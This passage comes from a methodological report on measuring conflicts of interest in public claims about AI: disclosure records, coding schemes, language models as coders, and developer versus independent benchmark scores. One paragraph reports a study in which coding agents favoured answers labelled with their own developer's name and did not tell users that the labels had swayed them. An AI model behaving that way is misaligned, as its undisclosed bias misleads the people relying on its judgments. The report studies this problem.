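Most charities in the United States file a public tax return called Form 990. It lists the pay of senior staff and the larger grants the charity made, so it is one of the few public sources of actual salaries for people who work on AI risk. Public copies usually omit donors' names, although private foundations have to name theirs. The returns also appear many months after the year they cover. Some donors give through a donor-advised fund, an account from which they recommend gifts. These gifts are recorded as grants from the organisation that runs the fund,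 so the original donor may remain hidden.

Securities filings give the best figures for the largest stakes. *Anthropic's 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already* (Lichtenberg, 2026) uses the ownership table in Anthropic's October filing to calculate that each co-founder held about 1.4% of the company, or roughly 240 million shares. A one-dollar rise in the share price is therefore worth about $240 million to each of them. If they give away 80%, as they have said they will, the same rise is still worth about $48 million to each.

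Even this table has gaps. Benjamin Mann has been at Anthropic since its founding but is not listed, so the size of his stake is not public. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, has moved 4.6 million shares to donor-advised funds. He still votes those shares but no longer owns them, and Lichtenberg left them out of Amodei's personal total. A company can also deliberately separate voting power from financial interest. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a special share that gives the co-founders' company 50.1% of the general stockholder vote but no right to any profits. That share is relevant to a study of power, but it does not increase the size of a financial stake.

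Ordinary employees do not appear in these tables, and a confidential filing like OpenAI's gives the public no table. The value of a stake also depends on the date, so the coding sheet should use the price on the day the person made the claim. Lichtenberg used a private price of $58.90 a share and noted that Wall Street estimates at the time, about $2 trillion for the company, would double each fortune. By late November Anthropic was a public company worth about $1 trillion, according to *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026).

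A compulsory register would make much of this investigation unnecessary. Danish doctors need permission to take money from drug companies, and the authorities publish the names of those who have permission. Bindslev, Schroll and colleagues (2013), in *Underreporting of conflicts of interest in clinical practice guidelines*, looked up the 254 doctors who had written 45 treatment guidelines. They found that 135 (53%) had a tie to a drug company within the previous three years, but only one guideline disclosed any ties.

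The register gave no amounts, left out travel costs and fees for single talks, and dropped each entry once the relationship ended. Bindslev and colleagues therefore searched other publications and Google for ties among a random quarter of the doctors who appeared to have none. Three of these 30 doctors had ties. If the same proportion of the rest did, the overall share with ties was 58% rather than 53%. Researchers who study AI have no comparable register, but they can search publications and Google in the same way.

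### The best model so far: research on social media

Bak-Coleman and colleagues combined several of these sources to study 295 papers about social media, by 1,210 authors, in *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and four related journals. They looked for ties to four companies that own social media platforms: Meta, X, Google and Microsoft. They counted an author as having a tie if the author had worked for one of these companies, received its funding or published with its employees within the journal's disclosure period. The researchers searched OpenAlex and the companies' award announcements, then checked every funding and employment tie by hand against another source.

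A careful reader could have found an industry tie in the text of 20% of the papers (95% range 15% to 25%). After the researchers searched for ties, the figure rose to 49% (43% to 55%). Authors explicitly declared no competing interests in 227 of the papers, but 42% of those papers (36% to 49%) had at least one tie.

These figures also count ties that don't involve money. Joint publication was the most common kind of tie, ahead of funding, and employment was fairly rare. A professor who wrote one paper with a Microsoft researcher may never have received anything from Microsoft. The 49% therefore overstates the share of papers whose authors had a financial stake, at least among the ties the search could find.

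The search also missed a lot of company funding. The researchers compared the public data with the CVs, where available, of the 80 academics who had edited some of the papers. Published funding statements or award lists showed only 14% (5% to 25%) of the years in which a company had funded an editor. The share of company-funded people the search found could be higher, because one visible year is enough to identify someone. If each funded year had an independent 14% chance of being visible, a search would find 53% of people with five such years. The real figure would be lower, because a grant that leaves no trace one year probably leaves none the next.

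CVs rarely reveal gifts, shares, board seats or consulting, so even the 14% may be too high. Researchers often depend on people to volunteer these details. Bak-Coleman and colleagues' own declaration is a good example of full disclosure. It lists conference accommodation that Google and Meta paid for, a paid talk at Amazon, and a $50,000 Meta grant from 2018 that one author worked on without receiving any of the money.

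Counting papers instead of people makes a large difference. Only 21% of the authors had a tie, less than half the share of papers, because a paper counts as tied if any of its authors has a tie. If three authors each had an independent 21% chance of a tie, their paper would have a 51% chance of counting as tied. Most public claims about AI come from one person at a time, so the figure for authors is more relevant.

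Ties were also concentrated among prominent researchers. The top 10% of authors accounted for 79% of the years of company funding and collaboration, and authors with six or more papers in the sample almost always had a tie. If AI is similar, it will be easy to find people without a stake but hard to find any who are as well known and well informed as those with one. The definition of bias compares people who differ only in their stake, and that comparison would be difficult to make at the top of the field.

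About a third of the editors had ties, as did 30% of the 82 reviewers who had agreed to be named. None of the papers disclosed these ties. Bak-Coleman and colleagues estimated that about 80% of the papers had a tie among their authors, editors or reviewers. This estimate is less reliable than the others because it assumes that anonymous reviewers resemble the few who were named.

The study found that authors with ties wrote a larger share of the papers on why people spread misinformation and a smaller share of those on how platforms work. Companies may have preferred research that treats their users as the source of the problem, or they may simply have funded people who already worked on misinformation. The researchers say they cannot tell which from their data. The study did not test whether authors with ties reached more favourable findings.

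### What researchers have counted in AI

Studies of AI research have mostly relied on one source at a time. Bosten and Kleinberg (2025), in *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024*, used authors' affiliations. They wrote a program to sort those listed on papers from the main archive of research on language processing, the field that produced today's chatbots. Terms such as "GmbH" or "OpenAI" marked a company, while "University" marked an academic or non-profit institution. Of 58,687 papers, 27.65% had at least one author from a company. The annual share stayed below 25% from 2002 to 2018, then rose to a peak of 36% in 2022.

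Bosten and Kleinberg say every such paper has a conflict of interest, without implying that it is biased. They count a paper even if only one of its ten authors works for a company, but they don't count company grants, even when those fund a professor's whole laboratory. Only 2.68% of the papers came entirely from companies, so nearly all of the total are collaborations.

Gnewuch, Ruas and colleagues (2025), in *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*, used funding statements instead. They identified the funders of 49,811 papers from ten leading AI conferences using Scopus, a commercial database that collects funders from acknowledgements. They used "Big Tech" loosely, for any funder that was neither public nor non-profit. Just under 10% of the papers from 2018 to 2022 acknowledged such a funder. The share peaked at 11% in 2020 and fell to 9% by 2022, possibly because companies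 had begun publishing important work on their own websites rather than at conferences.

In language processing, 11% of papers had company funding, while more than 25% of the papers in Bosten and Kleinberg's sample from the same years had a company author. The two samples overlap only partly, but much of the gap must come from the method, since employees rarely acknowledge their salaries as funding. Gnewuch and colleagues regard their figure as a lower bound because authors sometimes omit funders, and free computing power or model access may not appear as funding.

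They also found that company-funded papers were cited more, with a median of 86 citations, against 44 for papers with public or non-profit funding and 10 for papers with no recorded funder. Their best-known figures are that 12% of company-funded papers were highly cited, compared with 4% and 2% of the other two groups. These figures are less reliable because company-funded papers needed at least 570 citations to count as highly cited, while those with public or non-profit funding needed 893. Citations also measure only attention. Companies may fund better work, or release software that its users have to cite, without biasing any conclusion in their own favour.

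Several years earlier, Abdalla and Abdalla had looked at people rather than papers. They used CVs and websites to check computer science professors at Toronto, MIT, Stanford and Berkeley for ties to 14 large technology companies, and recorded each answer as yes, no or unknown.

| Group and type of tie | Yes | No | Unknown | Yes, as share of known | Possible range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All professors, direct funding | 77 | 72 | 118 | 52% | 29% to 73% |
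| All professors, any tie in their career | 125 | 23 | 119 | 84% | 47% to 91% |
| AI ethics authors, direct funding | 19 | 14 | 16 | 58% | 39% to 71% |
| AI ethics authors, any tie in their career | 32 | 1 | 16 | 97% | 65% to 98% |

The last column gives the range of possible percentages, from the case where none of the unknowns had a tie to the case where all of them did. The headline figures of 84% and 97% are probably too high, because professors without ties are more likely to end up as unknown. A single mention of a company grant is enough for a yes, but a no requires a CV complete enough to rule one out.

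The definition of a financial tie matters as much as the missing data. When Abdalla and Abdalla added graduate fellowships, internships and past jobs to direct funding, the share for all professors rose from 52% to 84%. An internship fifteen years ago is a weak reason to expect someone to slant a claim today. Among AI ethics researchers with known funding, 58% had received it directly from the listed companies, the same share as for AI professors overall. Lists of payers also go out of date quickly. This one included OpenAI but not Anthropic, which did not yet exist.

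All of these studies count researchers' ties. None compared the claims of people with and without ties, so they provide no evidence of bias in either direction. They also provide little information about executives and investors, who have much larger stakes and seldom publish at conferences.

### How missed stakes hide an effect

In the earlier example of 200 speakers, 60 of the 100 with a stake made favourable claims, compared with 40 of the 100 without one, a gap of 20 percentage points and a risk ratio of 1.5. Now suppose that a researcher finds only half of the stakes, and that the people with hidden stakes speak just like those with visible ones. The other 50 people with a stake then end up in the comparison group:

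visible stake: 30/50 = 60%

everyone else: (40 + 30)/150 ≈ 46.7%

gap ≈ 13.3 points

risk ratio = 0.60/0.467 ≈ 1.29

The 95% confidence interval was 1.12 to 2.00 with complete records and 0.97 to 1.71 with half the stakes missing. Because the second interval includes 1, the researcher might report no clear difference, although nobody's behaviour had changed.

The loss follows a simple rule. If *h* is the share of the comparison group with a hidden stake, then

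observed gap = true gap × (1 − *h*).

Here *h* is 50/150, or one third, so the researcher measures two thirds of the true gap. A second search like the one by Bindslev and colleagues can estimate *h*. If a thorough search of 30 random people from the comparison group found stakes for 10 of them, the corrected gap would be 13.3 ÷ (2/3) = 20 points. With so few people, *h* could plausibly be anywhere from about 19% to 51%, which would put the true gap between roughly 17 and 27 points. Allowing for chance in the claims themselves would widen that range.

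The correction fails if people with hidden stakes make favourable claims more or less often than people with visible ones. Suppose 80% of those with hidden stakes make favourable claims and only 40% of those with visible stakes do, perhaps because disclosure makes people careful. The average among people with a stake is still 60%. But the researcher would find favourable claims from 40% of people with a visible stake and 53% of everyone else, a risk ratio of 0.75, and would conclude that money makes people less favourable. If the 80% and 40% were swapped, the observed gap would be 40 points, twice the true one. A researcher can check for this by comparing the claims of people whose stakes were easy to find with those of people whose stakes turned up only in the second search.

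## Turning public statements about AI into data

Once researchers know who has a stake in AI, they need a fair sample of what those people say about it. They also need labelling rules that produce much the same results when someone else applies them to the same statements.

### Choosing the statements

News coverage is the easiest place to find statements, but it makes a poor sample. Nieman Lab (2021) reports that ideologically extreme members of the US Congress speak on television news more often than moderates. Tetlock (2006), in *Expert political judgment*, found that experts who weighed both sides of an argument were less overconfident than others and got somewhat less public attention.

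Coverage of AI has its own habits. Barakat (2024), in *Interrogating Mainstream Reporting on Artificial Intelligence*, examined New York Times articles from the first three months of 2024 and found that 67% of the people quoted worked in the commercial technology industry. The articles typically presented experts from outside the industry as sceptics or contrarians. Among leading AI academics in Britain and the United States, a very small number received most of the press mentions, according to the Reuters Institute's *Industry, Experts, or Industry Experts?*

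Journalists' quoting habits can make groups with the same views appear to differ. Suppose half of 100 company employees and half of 100 professors are optimistic about AI. Journalists quote 40 optimistic and 20 pessimistic employees, but 20 optimistic and 40 pessimistic professors. Among those quoted, 67% of employees and 33% of professors are optimistic, a risk ratio of 2, even though money has affected nobody's opinion.

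Researchers should fix their sources and dates before they read any statements. They might choose every launch post from ten named developers, all testimony on AI to one legislature, the annual reports of listed technology companies, the papers from three conferences and the interviews in four newspapers, all from 2026. They then collect every statement from these sources or a random sample. They should compare people within one type of source, since lawyers check an annual report but usually not a podcast. Testimony is especially useful because people with and without a financial stake answer the same committee's questions, although the committee chose whom to invite. Limiting the number of statements per person keeps one executive who speaks often from dominating the sample.

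Even a complete collection of public statements leaves out people who had no reason to speak. Someone who expects human-level AI within ten years has more reason to write a book about it than someone who expects it in a century. AI Impacts' *Publication biases toward shorter predictions* compares public statements with surveys, whose respondents need no such motive. It very roughly estimates that this bias makes the median public forecast less than a decade too early. People who join the field also tend to expect faster progress. According to AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts*, at least 29 of the forecasts made since 2000 in one collection came from AI researchers, compared with 12 from futurists and others.

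Researchers can add their own bias if they record only forecasts that something will happen. The same collection once included a bet between Ray Kurzweil and Mitchell Kapor on whether a computer would pass the Turing test (passing for human in conversation) by 2029. It listed Kurzweil's forecast that one would, but not Kapor's forecast that none would.

### A coding scheme

The table applies a simple scheme to three invented statements.

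| Field | "Our model does everything a junior accountant does." | "I doubt this model could help anyone break into a bank's computers." | "AI will transform the way we live." |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kind of claim | Capability claim | Risk statement | Forecast |
| Direction | High capability | Low risk | Unclear |
| Strength (1 to 3) | 3 ("everything") | 3 ("anyone") | Unclear |
| Hedging | None | "I doubt" | None |
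| Can anyone check it? | Yes, with a set of accounting tasks | Yes, by giving volunteers the model and a mock bank to attack | No |
| By when? | Now | Now | No date |

Strength is how far a claim goes, and hedging is how much confidence the speaker expresses in it. They need separate fields because a speaker can make a sweeping claim cautiously or a modest one with complete confidence. A sentence with two claims gets two entries, and a forecast of harm counts as both a forecast and a risk statement.

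Coders record a claim's direction but don't decide whether it is exaggerated. Other people should judge that using independent evidence, such as a model's results on accounting tasks. Researchers can score a dated forecast once the date has passed, but no evidence could settle whether AI has transformed the way we live.

Vague statements should stay in the data. People with a financial stake may prefer claims that nobody can check, and discarding those claims would hide that preference.

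### Hiding the speaker and measuring agreement

As in the soft-drink study, coders should not know the source of each text. Before coding begins, someone else should replace names, employers and products with neutral terms. "Our model" should become "the model", because "our" reveals that the speaker works for the developer. The date should stay, because coders need it to interpret phrases such as "within two years".

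Afterwards, coders can guess which speakers had a stake and explain why. They could guess well even if the blinding worked, because people with a stake may talk differently. Their explanations help show whether they recognised a famous phrase or simply assumed that an optimist must own shares.

At least two people should code the same statements separately. Suppose they sort 100 statements into favourable and unfavourable and agree on 80. Some of that agreement is luck. If each coder calls half the statements favourable at random, they will both say "favourable" about 25 times and both say "unfavourable" about 25 times, so chance alone gives 50% agreement. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the remaining room for agreement the coders achieved:

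kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

= (0.80 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.6.

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement between coders, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. If two coders each call 90% of statements favourable, chance would make them agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of statements, so actual agreement of 80% gives a kappa of about −0.11.

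Coding errors also affect the final result. In the earlier example, 60% of people with a stake and 40% of people without one made favourable claims. If the two coders are equally accurate and make their mistakes independently, 80% agreement implies that each gets about 11% of statements wrong. A researcher who relied on one coder would find shares of about 58% and 42%, so the gap would shrink from 20 points to between 15 and 16. Errors that depend on who is speaking are more dangerous, because they can create a gap where none exists. Kappa won't reveal these errors if both coders share a prejudice.

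### What companies tell their shareholders

*Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues, 2025) is the largest study to apply such methods to corporate statements about AI risk. It covers more than 30,000 annual reports (10-Ks) that over 7,000 companies filed with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) for 2020 to 2024. A program searched the reports for terms such as "machine learning" and found about 50,700 unique sentences containing them. In a random sample of 385 matches, only two were unrelated to AI. The researchers did not check how many relevant sentences the search missed.

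The share of companies that mentioned AI in the section on risks rose from 4% in 2020 to 43% in 2024. The share that mentioned it in the section describing the business rose from 12% to nearly 25%. In 2024, 26% of companies mentioned AI only as a risk and 7% only as part of their business.

Two of the researchers then read the 2024 reports of 50 companies: the 10 largest technology companies, 20 chosen at random, and 20 that had just begun to mention AI as a risk without describing it as part of their business. Of the 495 sentences the program had found, 51 were headings or remarks such as "we use AI" that did not discuss risk. The two researchers independently coded the other 444.

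| Type of risk | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Legal | 90% | 0.80 |
| Competitive | 82% | 0.60 |
| Reputational | 95.5% | 0.75 |
| Societal, such as fraud or discrimination | 93% | 0.82 |

Reputational risk had the highest agreement but not the highest kappa. The two figures imply that chance alone would have produced about 82% agreement, probably because few sentences mentioned reputation, so both coders usually answered "no".

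Legal and competitive risks were the most common in the 50 reports. The large technology companies often attributed societal risks to misuse by others and rarely to their own systems. None of the reports mentioned job losses, environmental damage or dangerous capabilities as risks of AI.

These results need cautious interpretation because companies have to report only risks that matter to their business or investors. A company that doesn't mention job losses isn't denying that AI will cause them, so its silence should be recorded as "no statement", not "low risk". Much of the language is also standard legal wording that could appear in almost any company's report. Meta, for example, warned that "there can be no assurance that the usage of AI will enhance our products". Such a warning does a company little harm and may protect it if investors later sue. The same is largely true of warnings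 in share-sale prospectuses.

The rise from 4% to 43% therefore doesn't show that companies became ten times as worried. The SEC was warning companies about misleading statements on AI during those years, and lawyers may have responded by adding a paragraph. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues did not measure how much of the text was boilerplate. A later study could measure this by counting sentences that reappear almost word for word in other companies' reports.

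### What the codes leave out

Launch announcements pose the opposite problem, because developers write them to impress. In *A natural language interface for everyday life*, Zhang, Blodgett and Markl (2026) studied the websites of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, focusing on models released in 2024 and 2025. They read the pages closely and discussed them each week instead of assigning codes.

They found long lists of capabilities that have little in common. OpenAI's examples of what GPT-5 could do included poetry and "understanding cancer risk". Meta listed six capabilities for its Llama 3 model: English, reasoning, coding, Hindi, Spanish and Portuguese. Words such as "planning" covered both an evening out and a research project. Google illustrated the promise "Learn anything" with a video in which its Gemini model turned one scientific paper into interactive graphics.

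The coding scheme would classify "Learn anything" as a very strong claim that nobody can check, and the video as a modest claim that anyone could check. It would not record that the video makes the slogan look proven. It would also split a list of thirty uses into thirty small claims, although a reader may come away thinking that the model can do anything. Researchers can capture some of these effects by also coding each page as a whole, noting how many uses it lists and how many come with a test result.

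Zhang and colleagues do their close reading as critics of capitalism, and they report no independent coding or comparison group. Another reader might find the same lists harmless, because most advertising for a general-purpose product has to mention many uses. Their examples show what to look for, but not how common it is or whether people without a financial stake write differently.

### Language models as coders

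Language models can cheaply code far more statements than people can. But the industry under study makes these models, and some of them are biased in favour of AI.

*Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models* (Trabelsi, Shaki and Kraus, 2026) asked 11 models 100 questions each about the best investments, careers, subjects to study and businesses to start, requesting five answers to each question. AI appeared in 75% of the lists overall, 61% of those about careers and 41% of those about investments, and it usually came first. These rates alone don't show bias, because nobody knows how often AI ought to appear.

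Their salary test is stronger because the estimates can be checked against wages in US government records. The models estimated pay for 1,002 AI jobs and 1,002 others matched by occupation, state, industry and level. They overestimated pay by 11.0% for AI jobs and 3.5% for the others, and all 11 models overestimated pay by more for AI jobs. When the researchers changed only the job title to one that involved AI, predicted pay rose by about 10%. In the matched pairs, AI jobs actually paid only 2.7% more.

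Some models also favour their own developer. Finke and Casper (2026), in *Corporate Loyalty*, asked 21 models from seven companies to discuss 206 negative news stories about those companies. They scored favouritism so that 0 means none and 1 means complete loyalty to the developer. Models from xAI scored 0.15, DeepSeek 0.08, Anthropic 0.05 and OpenAI 0.04. Models from Google, Meta and Alibaba showed no clear favouritism.

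These experiments tested advice and discussion, and a model might show less bias when it follows a coding scheme. Finke and Casper's study contains some evidence of this. Models from the same seven companies also scored the answers against written criteria, without being told which model had written them. They were no more generous when the story concerned their own developer. For the four companies whose models had shown favouritism, the confidence intervals rule out an effect as large as the one in the discussions.

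Names can still bias a model's scores. In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents from Anthropic and OpenAI sets of four answers and asked them to pick the best. One model had written all the answers, but the file attributed them at random to different models. On a set of mathematics questions, Anthropic's agent chose answers attributed to an Anthropic model 37% of the time and those attributed to a comparable OpenAI model 26% of the time. OpenAI's agent showed no such preference on those questions, though it favoured its own company's label on a set of everyday tasks. Neither agent told the user that the labels had affected its choices. On the everyday tasks, telling the agents to load only the questions and answers removed the bias from both.

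In *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, Germani and Spitale (2025) compared how four models evaluated 4,800 statements on social and political topics. The models agreed closely when the statements had no source attached, and much less when they did. Hiding the source is therefore as necessary with language models as it is with people.

Finke and Casper recommend using models from several companies, or no models at all. Using several developers' models should help balance out bias toward any one developer, but it can't remove a bias toward AI that all the models share, and the salary results suggest they might share one. People who don't know the speakers or the models' answers should therefore also code a random sample of the statements. Trabelsi and colleagues ran a small check of this kind after a model sorted job titles into AI and non-AI. A blinded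 expert agreed with 190 of the 200 labels.

In a study of financial stakes, researchers have to check whether the models' errors differ between people with and without a stake, because a model that is 95% accurate overall could still make most of its mistakes in one group.

### Registering the plan first

When researchers use a language model to label text, their choice of model and the wording of its instructions can change a study's conclusion. In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) repeated 37 labeling tasks from published social science with 18 models and several wordings of the instructions. They then tested 2,361 hypotheses using the models' labels and again using human labels. Even the best models led to a different conclusion from the human labels about 31% of the time. For 94% of the hypotheses where the human labels showed no effect, at least one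 combination of model and wording produced a statistically significant one.

A researcher who expects AI companies to exaggerate could therefore keep adjusting the model's labelling instructions until the labels support that view, perhaps without realising it. Human labels are a better safeguard. Baumann and colleagues found that analyses using 100 human labels alone produced false effects only about 10% of the time, though a sample that small will miss many real effects.

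They also recommend preregistration, which means publishing a dated plan before seeing the data. For claims about AI, the plan should list the sources and dates, the coding rules, the models and their exact instructions, and the main comparison. It should also include the coding sheet's entries on which claims would benefit each speaker. Researchers need to read some real statements to write good rules, but they can practise on statements from before the study period and leave those out of the results.

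Registered analysis plans often need correcting. After registering theirs, Finke and Casper discovered that they had reversed the scoring scales for two of their 25 questions and given inconsistent instructions about which statistical test to use. They fixed the scales, reported the more conservative test and published a list of the changes. They also marked their comparison of individual models as unplanned, so readers know to treat its results as tentative. One of the more interesting results was that, at each company whose models showed partiality, the newest model showed the least.

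## Checking developers' capability claims against independent tests

Many capability claims rest on a score from a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks for AI models. An outsider with access to the model and the tasks can repeat the test, so researchers can measure inflation in these claims more directly than by counting favourable statements.

### The paired comparison

The researcher looks for cases where a developer and an outsider gave the same model the same test, then subtracts one score from the other:

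estimated inflation = average of (developer's score − outsider's score)

The average difference between a developer's scores and independent scores has to keep the sign of each difference. If the developer's score is 4 points above the independent score on one test and 4 points below it on another, the average is zero, which suggests noise rather than inflation. Averaging only the sizes of the differences would give 4 points, the same result as if both scores were 4 points too high.

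The difference measures inflation only if both sides tested under the same conditions. Suppose a benchmark has 100 tasks, and a model always solves 50 of them, solves another 20 half the time and never solves the other 30. An outsider who allows one attempt per task will report about 60%. A developer who allows four attempts, and counts a task as solved if any of them works, will get

50 + 20 × (1 − 1/16) = 68.75.

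The gap is almost 9 points, although both reported honestly. Unequal conditions can also hide an inflated score. If a developer overstates its score by 5 points and an outside tester's better software raises the tester's score by 5 points, the gap is zero.

### What has to match

Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that runs its own tests, has described the many choices that go into even a simple benchmark. For agents, which carry out tasks in many steps, the most important choice is usually the harness, the software that gives a model its tools and manages its memory. The table shows how much results have changed with each condition. It also draws on tests by ARC Prize, a foundation that publishes puzzle benchmarks.

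| Condition | Example | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | OpenAI's o3 on ARC Prize's puzzles | The version released in 2025 did significantly worse than the December 2024 preview, as reported in The Decoder's *OpenAI's o3 is less AGI than originally measured* |
| Prompt and sampling settings | OpenAI's gpt-oss on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 science questions | 74% to 80%, a range that chance could explain (Epoch AI) |
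| Tools and harness | Kimi K2 Thinking on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test | Up to 15 points (Epoch AI) |
| Computing budget | GPT-6 Astra on the puzzle games of ARC-AGI-3, with one harness | 17.5% at low effort, 62.7% at maximum, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* |
| Number of attempts | GPT-5 Pro on 48 very hard mathematics problems | 13% in one run, 17% counting either of two, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* |

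Independent testers can get different results from each other for the same reasons. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) cites a model that scored 63.7 and 48.8 on the same general-knowledge test because the testers used different software.

Many mistakes by outside testers lower a model's score. Epoch AI found that some companies that host open models cut off answers early or return errors, which a tester may then count as wrong answers. Some of the gap between developers' scores and outsiders' scores may therefore come from outsiders failing to measure a model's full capability.

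### How few pairs exist

*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) gathered about 102,000 public results for 5,816 models, covering 49,865 model-benchmark pairs. For 98.2% of the pairs, only one party had reported a score. Both the developer and an outsider had reported scores for only 180 pairs, or about 0.4%.

Even those 180 are hard to interpret. The researchers looked for basic settings needed to repeat each test, such as the limit on answer length. Developers' reports included none of them, and outsiders' reports included 17% on average.

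In 94 of 181 groups of results reported by several organisations (52%), the scores differed by more than 5%. This doesn't show that developers score themselves higher, because the figure doesn't include the direction of the differences. The 5% threshold also doesn't account for chance, which can easily move a score by several points on a short test.

Developers were the only source of results for 15% of the combinations that involved agents, compared with 0.8% of those on safety. The choice of harness matters most on agent benchmarks, which are also the most closely related to claims about replacing workers.

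Developers also choose which benchmarks to report. *Balance of Benchmarks* (Lin and Lin, 2026) collected 5,371 developer-published scores for 354 model versions on 148 benchmarks, which covered only 10% of the possible combinations of version and benchmark. A score may be missing because the test was irrelevant or expensive, or because the result was poor. A paired comparison cannot detect poor results that were withheld, since it needs a published score from the developer.

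Developers' comparisons with their rivals have similar weaknesses. Türkoğlu (2026), in *The novelty exposed*, examined a random sample of 40 technical reports on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. In eight reports, the developers reran the rival models under one setup. In 22, they copied some or all of the comparison scores from elsewhere, so a gap between two models' scores could have come from differences in how they were tested. Eight reports included a third-party test.

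Two AI models coded these reports and a third settled their disagreements, but no person has checked the coding. The first two agreed fairly well on these three questions, with kappas of 0.73 to 0.88. The sample left out models whose documentation didn't link to a paper, which were probably the least well documented. It also doesn't cover the closed models that get most of the news coverage.

### How large the gap is

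Epoch AI took the best model it had tested from each of eight developers and compared its own GPQA Diamond score for that model with the developer's.

| Model | Developer's score | Epoch AI's score | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.7 | 84.5 | +1.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9 | 73.2 | +1.7 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5 | 71.7 | −0.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8 | 67.0 | +2.8 |
| Grok 4 | 87.5 | 87.0 | +0.5 |
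| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4 | 84.8 | +1.6 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1 | 70.7 | +0.4 |
| Mistral Large | 48.6 | 51.3 | −2.7 |

None of the eight differences was statistically significant, and Epoch AI concluded that systematic overestimation was rare. But the standard errors were 2 to 3 points, so a single comparison was unlikely to detect inflation of less than about 5 points. Averaging the eight differences gives a more precise estimate of +0.7 points, with a 95% interval from −0.7 to +2.0.

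Mistral had not reported a score, so Epoch AI used another tester's result that the company had endorsed. Without that pair, the mean is +1.1 points (0.2 to 2.1). This may reflect a small tilt in the developers' favour, but that reading rests on seven models, one simple test, and a decision to drop a pair after seeing the data. A one-point tilt would rarely change anyone's view of a model.

*Close, But How Close?* (2026), a larger study from SPAR, a research fellowship on AI safety, found a larger gap, with developers' scores averaging 5.0 points higher than outsiders' across 194 pairs (3.5 to 6.6). The gap did not differ clearly between American and Chinese developers. SPAR's *How We Built This* explains that an AI model matched the names of models and benchmarks across three databases, then helped judge whether the two tests in each pair had used the same method.

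The matching is the weak point because most public results omit their settings, so neither a person nor an AI model can confirm that paired results used the same methods. SPAR's own audit listed 27 problems with the method. One SPAR page also calls a gap of 0.2 points "typical", which is either a mistake or a sign that a few very large gaps account for most of the 5-point average. Several pairs may also come from the same model, and if the calculation treated them as independent, the interval is too narrow.

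The two studies suggest that developers' published scores are roughly one to five points higher than those outsiders measure. They don't show how much of the gap is exaggeration, because developers usually test their models under the best available conditions and outsiders often can't or don't.

Researchers could separate the two by using rivals as a control, as Michaely and Womack did when they compared each bank's advice on clients with its advice on other companies:

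excess gap = (developer's − outsider's score for the developer's own model) − (developer's − outsider's score for a rival's model)

Suppose a developer reports 80% for its own model and 73% for a rival's, while an outsider finds 75% and 72%. The developer's score is 5 points higher than the outsider's for its own model and 1 point higher for the rival's, so the excess gap is 4 points. If the developer used a better harness for every model, both gaps would grow by similar amounts and largely cancel. A remaining gap could still come from the developer knowing its own model better. The method also requires developers to test rivals' models themselves, and Türkoğlu found that only a minority do.

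### When the developer pays for the benchmark

In November 2024, Epoch AI announced FrontierMath, a benchmark of new, very difficult mathematics problems. A month later, OpenAI said that its o3 model had solved over 25% of them, when no other model could solve more than about 2%. The public learned only around that time that OpenAI had funded the benchmark.

Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* reports that OpenAI commissioned and owned 300 problems. OpenAI could see the solutions to all but 50, which Epoch AI planned to withhold. Epoch AI needed OpenAI's permission to disclose the company's involvement, and got it only shortly before the o3 announcement. Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known who was paying. According to The Decoder, only a verbal agreement barred OpenAI from training its models on the material.

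OpenAI claimed a score of 25% for o3 on FrontierMath, but the released model scored about 10% when Epoch AI tested it in April 2025 (Gülen, 2025, *OpenAI’s o3 claimed 25%, independent test says “try 10”*). The 15-point gap is weaker evidence of inflation than it appears, because the two tests differed in almost every respect. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* notes that OpenAI may have used a better harness and more computing power, and that the two organizations tested different sets of problems (180 against 290). ARC Prize's results suggest that the released model was also weaker than the preview. When announcing the score, OpenAI's chief research officer mentioned "aggressive test-time compute settings", as quoted in BusinessGhana's *OpenAI’s o3 AI model scores lower*. OpenAI's claim was probably accurate for a system that customers could not buy.

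The funding raises a separate question of whether seeing the problems helped OpenAI's models solve them. Researchers can test this by comparing a model's results on problems OpenAI has with its results on problems OpenAI doesn't have, without needing to match an outsider's settings to OpenAI's. Epoch AI has done this with two models from late 2025 and 2026.

| Model | Problems | Solved, of those OpenAI holds with solutions | Solved, of those held out |
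|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Pro | Tier 4 (hardest) | 18% of 28 | 50% of 20 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | Tier 4 | 25% of 28 | 55% of 20 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | Tiers 1 to 3 | 52% of 237 | 42% of 53 |

The GPT-5.2 Pro figures come from Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4*, and the others from Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*. On the hardest problems, both models did better on the ones OpenAI had not seen. In Tiers 1 to 3, the difference went the other way but was not statistically significant. Its rough 95% interval runs from −5 to +25 points, so the data don't rule out a substantial advantage on problems OpenAI had seen. The held-out problems might also be easier or harder than the rest. Running other companies' models on both sets would help show which.

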